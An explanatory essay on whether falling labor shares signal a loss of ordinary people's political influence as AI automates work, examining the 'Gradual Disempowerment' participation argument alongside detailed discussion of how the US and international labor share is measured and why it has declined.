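# Declining labor share and the political responsiveness of democracies

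## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

In many rich countries, workers receive a smaller share of national income than they did a few decades ago. *What is Work For?* (2026), a paper on work and politics in the age of AI, points to evidence that earlier technological progress shifted part of labor's share of income to the owners of capital. Trade unions have also lost members and organizational power across most rich democracies, according to the policy institute Chatham House, which describes a large body of research finding that political decisions favor the better-off. Some writers on artificial intelligence suspect that ordinary people have political influence largely because the economy and the state need their work, and that this influence will shrink as machines take over that work. If they are right, workers' falling share of income and political decisions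 that favor the better-off could be early signs of a larger loss of political influence.

Two measures recur in this debate. The labor share is the fraction of an economy's income that workers receive as wages and benefits, usually including an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their labor. If a bakery has $100,000 left after paying for a year's flour and electricity, and $60,000 of that goes to its workers, its labor share is 60 percent. Policy responsiveness is how much more likely a government is to adopt a policy when more of a group supports it. If a city council approves half of the bus routes that nearly all residents want and half of the routes that hardly any want, its responsiveness to residents is zero, even though they get some routes they like.

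### Control on purpose and control through dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of this argument. It examines what would happen if machines became better and cheaper than people at most jobs, including the jobs of governing, without anyone planning a takeover. Most writing about AI catastrophe instead imagines machines seizing control fairly suddenly. The paper starts from the participation argument, the claim that institutions today serve people largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.

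The paper describes economies and governments as currently "fairly aligned" with what humans want, though it clarifies in a footnote that this does not mean they satisfy everyone or are just. For example, people in rich countries can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas keep a long supply chain running, mostly out of self-interest, and because the buyers have money to spend, mainly from doing useful work themselves.

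Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep institutions serving their interests. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment is the benefit they get without trying, because the institution cannot run without human labor and thinking. A government that needs engineers, for example, has a reason to build schools even if nobody campaigns for them. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment may matter more, at least for states, and that people overlook it "because we have never seen its absence".

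The two overlap more than the terms suggest. The paper lists consumer choice under explicit control, yet its section on the economy treats ordinary shopping as the main channel for implicit preferences. Some explicit tools also work only when institutions depend on people. A strike, for example, puts little pressure on an employer who can use machines instead. The same may be true of voting, to a small extent. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once average citizens contribute less in taxes and work, a government will lose less by ignoring them or rolling back their rights.

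One of the six, David Duvenaud, went further in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He thinks citizens' control over their governments is already weak, even in democracies, and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." As one example, he thinks that Canadian health officials would have preferred longer pandemic lockdowns, and that the government ended them sooner because it needed people to get out and run the economy. The example illustrates the mechanism well but is poor evidence for it, because many voters were also tired of lockdowns and a government worried about the next election might have done the same thing.

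### What the state needs people for

Kulveit and colleagues identify three ways states depend on their citizens that AI could weaken. The first is tax revenue. Most governments rely largely on taxing what their citizens earn, so they gain when citizens are skilled and productive. If AI systems did much of the work, much of the revenue would come from AI profits, and governments would have less reason to invest in people. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which relies mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its people.

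Governments also need people to serve in their security forces. A government cannot safely mistreat the population its soldiers and police come from, because those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both restraints and help governments predict and stop the protests and revolts that populations have had as a last resort.

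People use their own judgment when they write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI systems took over much of the drafting and judging, people would have less discretion, and the law might become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

These dependencies involve different people. The state depends on nearly everyone who earns a living for taxes, but on only a small number of judges, lawyers and officials to run the courts. Their discretion protects the public only as far as they share its interests. The dependencies could also weaken at different times. A country could automate its police while almost everyone still had a job, with little change in its labor share.

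Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income could replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would solve the political problem. The state would hand out money to citizens instead of having to collect it from them, which would give it leverage over them and remove one of its reasons to listen to them. Ownership of capital might work better. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), an economics paper, treats a falling labor share as a fairly minor concern in itself and places the political danger in cases where workers do not own a significant portion of the capital. Shareholders' income does not depend on the government's annual budget, though a government could still tax or seize it.

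### The argument as premises

Without its details about AI, the participation argument has five premises and a conclusion. They are narrower than the six core claims in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which also cover culture, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

1. Institutions now serve ordinary people's needs and preferences to a fair degree. Studies that compare public opinion with the policies governments adopt can test this, and so can plainer measures such as health and schooling.
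2. They do so largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. The tests here are historical and comparative: whether rulers extended schooling or the vote when they came to need more taxpayers and soldiers, and how states with oil money treat their citizens.
3. That dependence is falling, or will fall as machines replace people. The labor share bears on this premise, as do the sources of government revenue and the number of people whom armies and public offices employ.
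4. When dependence falls, votes and legal rights do not make up for the loss. A test needs cases in which a population became less necessary while its formal rights stayed in place.
5. Influence lost in one system speeds up the loss in others, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape policy. Research on lobbying, campaign money and the political reach of the wealthy belongs here.

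Conclusion: institutions decouple from ordinary people.

The argument relies mostly on the claim that dependence on people is the main reason institutions behave well. A falling labor share and unresponsive policy cannot establish this, even if both are real, because something else, such as union decline, could cause both. Weaker unions can mean lower pay, and they also leave poorer voters without an organization that, as Chatham House notes, used to mobilize them. A defender of the argument could fairly answer that unions are themselves a case of dependence, since their power comes from the ability to withhold work, but this makes the two explanations hard to tell apart in the data.

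In Duvenaud's version, governments have always served citizens mainly because they needed them, and citizens never had much deliberate control. If so, studies showing that policy ignores what poorer people want describe the normal state of affairs. These studies would fit the participation argument but would not show whether anything is eroding.

### Decoupling as a trend

Decoupling is a lasting fall in the effect that ordinary people's needs and preferences have on what institutions do, even if formal rights stay the same. A single bad government is not enough to count. People can also keep getting policies they like after decoupling, for reasons that have nothing to do with them, such as someone more powerful wanting the same policies. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a future, which they call relative disempowerment. Crime is lower, public services are more efficient and elections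 still take place, but citizens can change less and less by voting. Rising living standards would therefore not rule out decoupling, and a recession would not be evidence for it.

The definition does not specify who gains the influence that ordinary people lose. Kulveit and colleagues fear that eventually no human would hold it. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that states would lose their incentive to put citizens' interests first, but expects power to gather in a fairly small group of capital owners, executives and officials. Davidson guesses that if the technical problem of aligning AI is solved, the chance that all humans still lose power is about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also describes AI concentrating the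 world economy and breaking democratic institutions, and calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely event with very bad consequences. These futures would look much the same to someone outside the elite for a long time, and all of them count as decoupling.

A bias toward the better-off could be an early sign of the decline this argument predicts only if it is growing. Suppose that in some country, a policy's chance of adoption rises by 20 percentage points when support among the affluent (people at about the 90th percentile of income) goes from low to high, and by 5 points when support among everyone else does. If researchers find the same numbers for the 1970s and the 2010s, political influence is unequal, perhaps shamefully so, but ordinary people have not lost any over that period. If the figure for everyone else fell from 15 in the 1970s to 5 by the 2010s, they have. A widening gap alone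 would be ambiguous. If the figure for the affluent rose from 20 to 30 while the figure for everyone else stayed at 5, influence would be more unequal, but ordinary people would have as much effect on policy as before.

Responsiveness might fall because parties polarized or courts loosened the rules on campaign money, even in a country that needed its workers as much as ever. A real fall therefore supports the participation argument only if it happened where dependence on workers had already fallen, or was at least larger there than elsewhere.

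Finding no trend, however, would be only weak evidence against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow as machines take over more tasks, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If political influence followed a similar path, every indicator could look healthy until late in the process. This is a reason for caution, but also a weakness in the argument, because it makes the forecast hard to refute with current data.

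### A decline that the authors do not assume

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues write that the share of US GDP going to labor "has stayed remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century". A footnote connects this to the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1961 counted a stable labor share among the "stylized facts" of economic growth. Many economists would dispute that stability for recent decades. The paper uses the figure to show that the economy still consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which labor's share falls toward zero. Their argument would hold even if the share had never fallen, and a modest past decline does little to strengthen it.

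Other writers claim that the process has already begun. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that it is "happening in a few small ways already". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that democracy ultimately rests on the population being necessary to the economy, and worries that the loss of this leverage is already starting. His nearby evidence is mostly about wealth at the top. The largest personal fortune, at roughly $700 billion, is now bigger relative to the US economy than John D. Rockefeller's was, and spending on data centers ties the interests of technology companies to those of the government. These facts could show that a few people have gained influence over policy, but not that employers or governments have come to need workers less. Later writing also states the forecast with more certainty. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that institutions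 "might drift", while *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing the use of AI, presents it as a given that governments become "far less responsive" once AI displaces people as the main source of growth.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the labor share as one measure of human influence, along with the share of GDP that goes to AI and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. But the labor share measures what workers are paid, which is only loosely related to how much anyone needs them. *Resolving the automation paradox* mentions market power and rent extraction, in which firms collect more income than competition would allow, as possible causes of the observed declines. A company that uses such power to hold down wages still needs its workers, who have lost income and perhaps bargaining power but are no easier to replace.

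## How the labor share is measured and how far it has fallen

Economists write the labor share as a fraction:

labor share = (employees' compensation + estimated labor income of the self-employed) ÷ output

*Perspectives on the Labor Share*, a survey of the evidence (Karabarbounis 2023), includes in compensation wages, bonuses, tips, severance pay, some stock options, and employers' contributions to pensions and social insurance. A chief executive's bonus goes into the same total as a cleaner's hourly pay, so the labor share can hold steady while most workers' pay falls behind that of top earners. Output here means value added, such as the $100,000 the bakery had left after paying for flour and electricity.

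Economists once thought the labor share hardly changed. John Maynard Keynes called its stability "a bit of a miracle" in 1939, and the steady 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues cite reflects the same view. But in 1958 Robert Solow wrote that the constancy "may be an optical illusion". Much of the argument since then has been about accounting, because statistical agencies do not divide income into labor and capital as economists do.

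### One economy, many labor shares

Imagine a small country that produces $1,000 million a year and, for simplicity, has no sales taxes. Its income goes to four groups.

| Type of income | $ million |
|---|---|
| Employees' wages and benefits | 540 |
| Income of the self-employed | 100 |
| Rent on housing | 100 |
| Company profits, before depreciation | 260 |

Employees' pay alone is 54 percent of the total. Some of what the self-employed earn is also pay for work, but nobody records how much. Karabarbounis gives the example of an Uber driver, who earns money both for driving and for supplying the car, while the tax authorities see only a single sum. Counting all self-employment income as capital income leaves the labor share at 54 percent, and Karabarbounis considers this the least satisfactory option.

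Statisticians can instead assume that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees. If employees earn $20 an hour and the self-employed work 4 million hours a year, $80 million of self-employed income counts as labor income and the labor share is 62 percent. They can also assume that self-employed income splits between labor and capital in the same proportion as all other income. This is equivalent to leaving self-employed income out of the calculation, so the labor share is $540 million divided by $900 million, or 60 percent.

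The two-point gap between the methods can widen. Suppose the incomes of the self-employed double while their hours, and everything else, stay the same. Output is now $1,100 million. The equal-pay method still counts only $80 million of self-employed income as labor income, so the labor share drops from 62 to 56 percent. The equal-split method still gives 60 percent. Whether labor's share has really fallen depends on whether the self-employed are earning more from their skill and effort or from their equipment, which the accounts don't show.

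The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official US series, assumes that self-employed people are paid at the same rate as employees. BLS's *Estimating the US labor share* reports that in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, the pay assigned to the self-employed under this assumption exceeded their total income, which is impossible. The article also reports that the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin traced about a third of the decline they observed to this assumption. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, DiSalvo and York estimate that the official method treated less than a fifth of self-employed income as capital income in 1990 and treats about half of it that way now. Karabarbounis prefers the equal-split method, partly because incorporating a business does not in itself change how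 it produces things.

Depreciation affects the level even more. Suppose $150 million of the country's output each year only replaces worn-out machines and buildings. Spending that money on anything else would run down the country's capital. Leaving it out raises the labor share from 62 to 73 percent. BLS considers this net measure better for seeing how workers share in what is available to consume, and the gross measure better for seeing whether pay keeps up with productivity. Karabarbounis prefers the gross measure, in part because agencies have to estimate depreciation and can get it wrong. But he also notes that firms have shifted toward computers and software, which wear out or become obsolete quickly. That shift lowers the gross labor share over time even if owners take home no more than before.

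Housing also complicates the measure, because official statistics include the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes and count almost all of it as capital income. Without housing, the invented country's labor share is 69 percent. When housing becomes a larger part of the economy, the labor share falls even if no employer has cut pay or replaced workers with machines. The economist Matthew Rognlie has pointed out that estimates of the rent homeowners would pay may be very inaccurate. Karabarbounis agrees but still includes housing in his preferred measure for the whole economy, since workers and owners of capital are often the same people.

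The labor share also depends on how statisticians classify software. Suppose the country's firms spend $40 million a year on it, and statisticians have always treated this as a cost that firms use up within the year, like electricity. If they reclassify software as an investment because it lasts longer, measured output rises from $1,000 million to $1,040 million. The extra $40 million counts as capital income, so the labor share falls from 62 to about 60 percent even though no one's pay has changed. US statisticians do treat software, research and other intellectual property as investment. Karabarbounis thinks they are right to, since this spending brings its owners income in later years, and he lists Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng among the economists with other views. The choice affects the net labor share much less. If $30 million worth of old software becomes obsolete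 each year, net output rises by only $10 million, and the net labor share falls by less than one point.

The last problem concerns people who own the company they work for. A dentist with an incorporated practice can take money out as salary or as profit, and tax rules may favor profit. In an economy with $1 billion of income, if such owners move $30 million from salary to profit, the measured labor share falls from 62 to 59 percent even though they do the same work. Matthew Smith and co-authors have studied this in the United States. It may be the most misleading of these distortions for the participation argument, because the labor share falls while the country depends on the owners' work as much as before.

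So the same country in the same year can have a labor share of anywhere from 54 to 73 percent. Real figures also depend on the definition. Karabarbounis reproduces the US accounts for 2019, when employees' compensation was $11.4 trillion and GDP was $21.5 trillion, a ratio of 53 percent. Leaving self-employed income and taxes on production out of the denominator, as he recommends, raises it to about 62 percent. Labor shares from different sources are therefore hard to compare. Within a single series, a questionable choice distorts the trend only if the disputed item grows or shrinks relative to the economy, as several have.

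### The official US series

The official series covers businesses outside farming, about three quarters of the economy, and begins in 1947. The labor share peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). It stayed within a fairly narrow band for the rest of the century, averaging 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 61.7 percent in the 1990s (S&P Global, 2026). After 2000 it fell faster. It dropped below 60 percent for the first time in 2005, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and has averaged 55.5 percent since the start of 2020, according to S&P Global.

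The labor share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in the series, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Three months earlier, the agency had announced a record low of 52.8 percent in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. These figures come from different editions of the data, so the difference between them does not reliably measure the fall. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a version of the series in the St. Louis Fed's online database, gives comparable figures for both quarters as of November. In these data, the labor share fell by 0.7 percent (about a third of a percentage point) over the quarter and by 1.6 percent (a little under one point) over the year.

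Revisions also complicate longer comparisons. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares the recent lows with 63.9 percent in early 2000, which would mean a loss of about 11 points. But the figure for 2000 comes from data published in 2017, and the agency has since revised its estimates. The 2017 edition put the labor share at 58.4 percent in late 2016, while the 2026 data imply an average of about 56 percent for 2017. Some of the 11-point loss may therefore come from revisions. The averages from S&P Global avoid most of this problem because the company published them together. They imply a loss of about 6 points between the 1990s and the 2020s, and the latest quarters are lower still.

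A single quarter is also weak evidence of a trend because the labor share moves with the business cycle. BLS found that it fell by an average of 1.3 points in the first three quarters of recovery from the six recessions before 2017, as output picked up before hiring and wages did. The pandemic seems to have had a similar effect. S&P Global reports that *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, by Audoly, Guerin and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2026), found that the recent fall resembled those after previous recessions. However, the recent fall started from an unusually low level.

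The labor share can fall even when pay rises, if output grows faster than pay. According to figures in BLS's release, hourly compensation rose 0.7 percent after inflation over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.4 percent.

### Why another US figure is below half

News reports in December 2026 put the share lower, with employees' compensation at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), citing Commerce Department data. Gross domestic income is the total income earned from production in the country, and in principle it equals GDP. The department's own release, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), shows that profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion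 in the second.

This second measure, the compensation share, differs from the official labor share in several ways:

- It leaves out everything the self-employed earn, which makes it lower.
- It includes housing, where almost no income goes to employees, and this also lowers it.
- It includes government, which spends heavily on staff and has little capital income in the accounts. This pushes it up.
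- It divides pay by total income, while BLS divides pay by the value of what businesses produce. The two totals should match but never quite do, since they come from different records.

BLS also publishes an annual labor share with a different estimate of self-employed pay, which combines two methods and scales the combined estimate so that it cannot exceed what the self-employed actually earned. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* gives this share as 67.7 percent for 2000, several points above the quarterly series for that year.

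The compensation share series goes back to 1929 and follows a different path from the official series. In FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, the share was 49.5 percent in 1929, peaked at 58.4 percent in 1970 and was 56.6 percent in 2000. The 2025 figure, after a revision in September 2026, is 50.9 percent. International Business Times writes that 2026 is on track to be the first year on record in which workers receive less than half of the country's income. But it would be the first since 1929, when the share was also slightly below half.

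The compensation share excludes the income of people who work for themselves, and many more Americans did so in 1929, especially on farms. Its level therefore does not show that workers are back where they were before the Depression. When a farmer's daughter took a factory job, her pay began to count toward the compensation share, even if she earned no more than she had on the farm. DiSalvo and York find that the self-employed received about 18 percent of net income in the late 1940s and about 10 percent by 1970, mainly because farming declined. Part of the rise in the compensation share up to 1970 therefore reflects the move from self-employment to wage work, which raised the peak from which the share has since declined.

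### What is left after the corrections

Karabarbounis calculated the US labor share in six ways. The table gives the change in each measure's long-term trend since the Second World War, and the pace of decline in the most recent period.

| Measure | Change in trend, 1946–2022 (points) | Change per decade, 1996–2022 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, self-employed income split like other income | −6.5 | −1.8 |
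| Whole economy, self-employed paid like employees | −9.3 | −2.3 |
| Without housing | −4.5 | −2.0 |
| Without government | −8.4 | −2.0 |
| With an estimated return on government property | −5.1 | −2.3 |
| Corporations only | −7.2 | −3.3 |

All six measures fall, and their rates of decline are most similar in the most recent period. Housing accounts for about 2 of the 6.5 percentage points lost since 1946, but it cannot explain the recent decline, because the labor share fell slightly faster after 1996 when housing is excluded. Self-employment cannot explain it either, because the US corporate measure, which excludes unincorporated businesses, government and housing, fell fastest of all.

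The measures differ more over the earlier decades. The corporate labor share barely moved between 1946 and 1995, while the first measure in the table was already falling by 1.6 points a decade from 1971. The first measure was one point lower in 2022 than in 1929, and the second was eight points lower. The first measure rose until the end of the war and then fell by about nine points, so comparing only its two end years shows something like the century of stability that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

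The decline also appears across most of the economy. Karabarbounis compared average labor shares in 20 US industries before and after about 2004 and found that they fell in 16. The labor share fell by nearly 12 points in manufacturing and by at least 14 in wholesale trade. It rose only in agriculture, utilities, arts and entertainment, and a mixed group of other services. Nearly all of the national decline came from changes within industries rather than from the growth of industries that spend little on labor. Mismeasurement of a single sector is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline.

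None of the six measures removes depreciation, but DiSalvo and York do. They start with gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026 and subtract what no person receives, which is depreciation (nearly 17 cents of every dollar) and taxes on production and corporate income (about 10 cents). They object in particular to the treatment of tariff revenue, which the gross figures count as income that did not go to labor and commentators then describe as income for capital. Employees received 68.3 percent of what remains, compared with about 69 percent in the late 1940s and 75 percent in the 1970s. DiSalvo and York conclude that labor's share has made "a round trip" and that talk of a record low is misleading.

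DiSalvo and York are right that capital does not take half of the country's income. Its share of net income is between 23 and 32 percent, depending on how one treats the self-employed. But like the comparison with 1929, their claim that the labor share has returned to its level in the late 1940s leaves out the self-employed, who had 18 percent of net income then and have 9 percent now. If self-employment income splits between labor and capital in the same proportion as other income, their figures imply that the labor share fell from about 84 percent to 75 percent. If all of it is pay for work, the labor share fell from 87 to 77 percent. The labor share is back where it started only if all self-employment income is income from capital, and DiSalvo and York cite research suggesting that it is mostly labor income.

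DiSalvo and York's figures for recent years are more useful, because the self-employed have received a fairly steady share of income since the late 1980s. The share of net income that clearly goes to capital rose from 17 percent in 2000 to 22.6 percent in 2026, so workers' share must have fallen by roughly 5 points. Some of this shift could reflect lower corporate taxes, since the figures count profits after corporate tax. The largest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before AI tools were in wide use.

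This net measure also removes most of the distortion from counting software as investment, which inflates gross output a good deal but net output only a little, as in the invented country. A decline of about 5 points since 2000 therefore remains after correcting for self-employment, housing or depreciation, and probably for most of the software problem as well. Neither the corporate measure nor the net one excludes owners who report their pay as profit, so some of the 5 points may still be pay that was reported this way.

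For the participation argument, the timing of the decline matters about as much as its size. The decline is clear in every measure only from the late 1990s, so it could have caused political changes after that date, but not the unequal influence that already existed in the 1970s or 1980s. It is also modest compared with a forecast in which labor's share falls toward zero. By the net measure, American workers still receive about three quarters of the income that reaches people.

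### Other countries

Karabarbounis found that the labor share fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies, including Germany, France, Japan, China, India and Mexico. It rose in Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom. He saw no obvious connection between these changes and a country's geography, wealth or initial labor share.

The size of the world decline depends on when one starts, partly because fewer countries have data for earlier years.

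| Period | Countries | Part of world GDP | Median country (points) | Average weighted by GDP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2019 | 16 | 39% | −8.6 | −7.8 |
| 1980–2019 | 27 | 52% | −6.7 | −5.9 |
| 1995–2019 | 57 | 85% | −2.5 | −2.6 |

The larger samples show smaller declines, partly because they cover shorter periods. Countries also differ more than the averages suggest. In the sample that begins in 1995, the labor share rose in at least a quarter of them.

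Measurement is also harder outside the United States. The international accounts have no separate entry for self-employed income, so researchers use the earnings of unincorporated businesses as a stand-in. Karabarbounis warns that this is imperfect, since some of these businesses pay their owners a wage and some self-employed people have incorporated. The OECD, like BLS, assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees. In one set of figures, it had to count people instead of hours for a few countries, including Japan and Korea. That would understate the labor income of the self-employed where they work longer hours than employees.

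Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton argue that much of the decline outside the United States depends on how researchers treat housing and self-employment. Karabarbounis doubts such explanations. He thinks it unlikely that most countries, including ones as different as India and France, went through the same changes in housing or in the make-up of their economies, and he looks for a common cause, most likely a technological one. His argument is reasonable but not decisive, because housing became more expensive in many rich countries over the same decades, and this could itself be the common cause. His world figures cannot settle the question, since they include housing and rely on an assumption to divide self-employed income between labor and capital.

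In the United States, leaving out housing removes about a third of the decline since 1946. A correction of that size elsewhere would still leave most of the decline since 1980 in place, but the US correction may not fit countries with different housing markets and many more self-employed people. The evidence for a worldwide fall in workers' share of income is therefore weaker than the evidence for a fall in the United States. The countries that are exceptions to the decline also make it harder to treat the labor share as a gauge of political influence. Russia's labor share has risen since the early 1990s, but few people would say that Russian citizens have gained influence over their government in that time.

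## Why the labor share falls, and what that does to wages and bargaining power

A labor share can fall because employers need workers less, because workers have lost the means to press for higher pay, or because customers have moved to companies that spend little on wages. Only the first directly supports the claim that institutions are becoming less dependent on people. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, counted more than 12,000 books, articles and papers on the subject from a single decade and concluded that economists still do not firmly understand the cause. The published estimates of how much each cause contributed add up to many times the actual decline.

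### How a standard formula divides income

Economists often describe production with a formula that combines capital, K (machines, buildings and software), with labor, L (hours of work). If firms compete and pay for each according to what it adds to output, income divides like this:

capital's income ÷ labor's income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

The number a, between 0 and 1, reflects how heavily production relies on capital. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily firms can replace labor with capital. If s is 1.25, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use 1.25 percent more capital per hour of labor.

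Suppose a is 0.4 and K/L is 1. Capital then earns two thirds as much as labor, and the labor share is 60 percent. If capital per worker doubles, machines become more plentiful and each one earns less relative to the wage. With s at 1.25, that drop is 43 percent, but there are twice as many machines, so capital's total earnings still rise relative to labor's and the labor share falls. The labor share rises if s is 0.8, because each machine then earns 58 percent less relative to the wage, which is too large a drop for doubling the number of machines to offset.

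| | Before | After doubling, s = 1.25 | After doubling, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 60% | 56.6% | 64.1% |
| Output per worker | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| Wage | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Wages rise in both cases, by 26 and 39 percent, because each worker has more equipment. If s is 1, the labor share stays at 60 percent however much capital the economy accumulates.

Firms with market power keep part of what this formula would give to workers and owners of capital. Karabarbounis accounts for this with two ratios. The first is the markup, which is a product's price divided by the cost of making one more unit. The second is what an extra hour of work earns the firm divided by what the firm pays for it. The actual labor share is the competitive share divided by both ratios. A markup of 1.1 lowers a 60 percent share to 54.5 percent. If the firm also earns 1.1 times what it pays for an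 extra hour of work, the share falls to 49.6 percent.

### Cheaper capital

Computers and electronics cost 52 percent less in 2021 than in 2001, after adjusting for quality. As equipment gets cheaper, firms buy more of it per worker, and the labor share falls if s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1. In a 2014 study, Karabarbounis and Neiman found that the labor share had fallen more in countries where the price of investment goods had fallen faster, and they used this pattern to estimate s at 1.25. By their estimate, the worldwide drop of about 25 percent in the relative price of investment goods accounts for about half of the global decline in the labor share.

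Most other studies put the elasticity below 1, in which case cheaper capital would have raised the labor share. Karabarbounis replies that studies of individual factories miss substitution between firms. For example, one firm might use only workers and another only machines. Neither can replace labor with capital, but if the second firm's product becomes cheaper and customers switch to it, the economy as a whole replaces labor with capital.

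Factory-level estimates can be too low, but this does not show that the true figure is above 1. *Resolving the automation paradox* uses data for whole economies and estimates 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries combined, though the second figure is imprecise. Grossman and Oberfield also point out that investment goods became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though more slowly, while the labor share held steady. They cite Glover and Short, who found no link between investment prices and labor shares after changing which data they included or counting interest rates as part of the cost of capital. Cheaper capital is therefore a possible but doubtful cause of the decline.

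### Automation of tasks

Automation can lower the labor share at any elasticity. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by capital. At a bank, the tasks might include counting out cash and advising customers. When a cash machine takes over the first task, a rises in the formula. If a goes from 0.40 to 0.45 while K/L is 1, the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent for any value of s.

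Pay and employment need not fall when the labor share does. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also makes production cheaper, so firms may expand and hire more people for the tasks that remain. It can also create new tasks, such as maintaining cash machines. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation always lowers the labor share and new tasks always raise it, so the share can stay the same through a long period of automation if enough new tasks appear. They conclude that displacement sped up and new tasks appeared more slowly in the three decades before their study. According to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary of their research, displacement reduced the demand for labor in US manufacturing by about 30 percent between 1987 and 2017.

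Studies of robots suggest that automation affects workers differently from other investment. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that wages and employment fell in areas more exposed to robots, relative to other areas, while exposure to other kinds of capital had the opposite effect. In Germany, Dauth and co-authors found that new service jobs offset the manufacturing jobs lost in exposed areas, but the labor share in those areas still fell relative to other areas.

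Automation's effect on a whole economy is harder to estimate. David Autor and Anna Salomons studied 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007 and attributed a fall of about 7 points in the labor share to automation. They had no direct measure of automation, so they used productivity growth that the same industry shared across countries. Grossman and Oberfield doubt that the result carries over to the national labor share. If new technology mainly makes each hour of work more productive and s is below 1, an industry that advances faster than the rest will see its labor share fall. But when the whole economy advances, wages rise everywhere and the national share recovers. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that, under these assumptions, comparing industries should give a coefficient of −0.54 for productivity growth, close to the −0.58 that Autor and Salomons found. The pattern across industries could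 therefore appear even in a country whose overall labor share never changed.

### Large firms with small wage bills

An industry's labor share can fall even if the labor share at every firm stays the same. Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size, and one pays 70 percent of its value added to workers while the other pays 40 percent. The industry's labor share is 55 percent. If the second firm grows to 70 percent of the industry, the industry's labor share falls to 49 percent.

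Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found a similar pattern in US census records on firms in six sectors, covering 1982 to 2012 for most sectors. In manufacturing, compensation's share of value added fell by 18.5 percentage points, but by only 0.24 points at the average surviving firm. Almost all of the decline came from the growing weight of firms that spend little of their income on workers. In the other five sectors, the data allowed only a comparison of payroll with sales. Payroll's share of sales rose at the average surviving firm, while reallocation between firms pulled the overall share down.

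Autor and colleagues argue that globalization and new technology have made it easier for customers to find the best offer, which favors the most productive firms. These firms tend to charge higher markups, so less of each dollar they earn goes to wages. In all six sectors they studied, labor's share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated in a few companies. The link disappeared when they measured concentration by employment instead, which suggests that firms could come to dominate a market without hiring in proportion.

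Workers inside the winning firms did not necessarily keep their share. Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent studied manufacturing plants from 1967 to 2012 and found that the plants responsible for the decline had not always had low labor shares. Their shares fell as they grew. The two studies are compatible, because the reallocation figure in Autor and colleagues' work also includes firms that grow while their labor share falls. Output grew faster than pay at these successful firms, but we cannot tell from either study whether their workers became easier to replace or failed to win part of the gains.

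### Higher markups

Some economists blame market power more generally. Simcha Barkai estimated the cost of US firms' capital and treated whatever value added was left after that cost and wages as pure profit. By this measure, profit's share of value added rose by 13.5 percentage points between 1984 and 2014. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated markups directly from company accounts and found that the average rose from 21 percent above cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016.

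The second estimate is hard to believe as an explanation for the fall in the labor share. If nothing else changed, a rise in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 would cut a labor share of 60 percent to about 45 percent, a far larger fall than any in the official data. Karabarbounis thinks that markups have risen but that an increase of this size makes no economic sense. The result also depends on which costs the researchers count. James Traina included spending on marketing and management, which has grown at large companies, and found a much smaller rise. Barkai's estimate is weak in a different way, because it depends heavily on interest rates, which jumped around 1980 without a matching rise in the labor share. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated a smaller rise in markups, about 6 percentage points worldwide over four decades, and attributed about half of the fall in the labor share to it.

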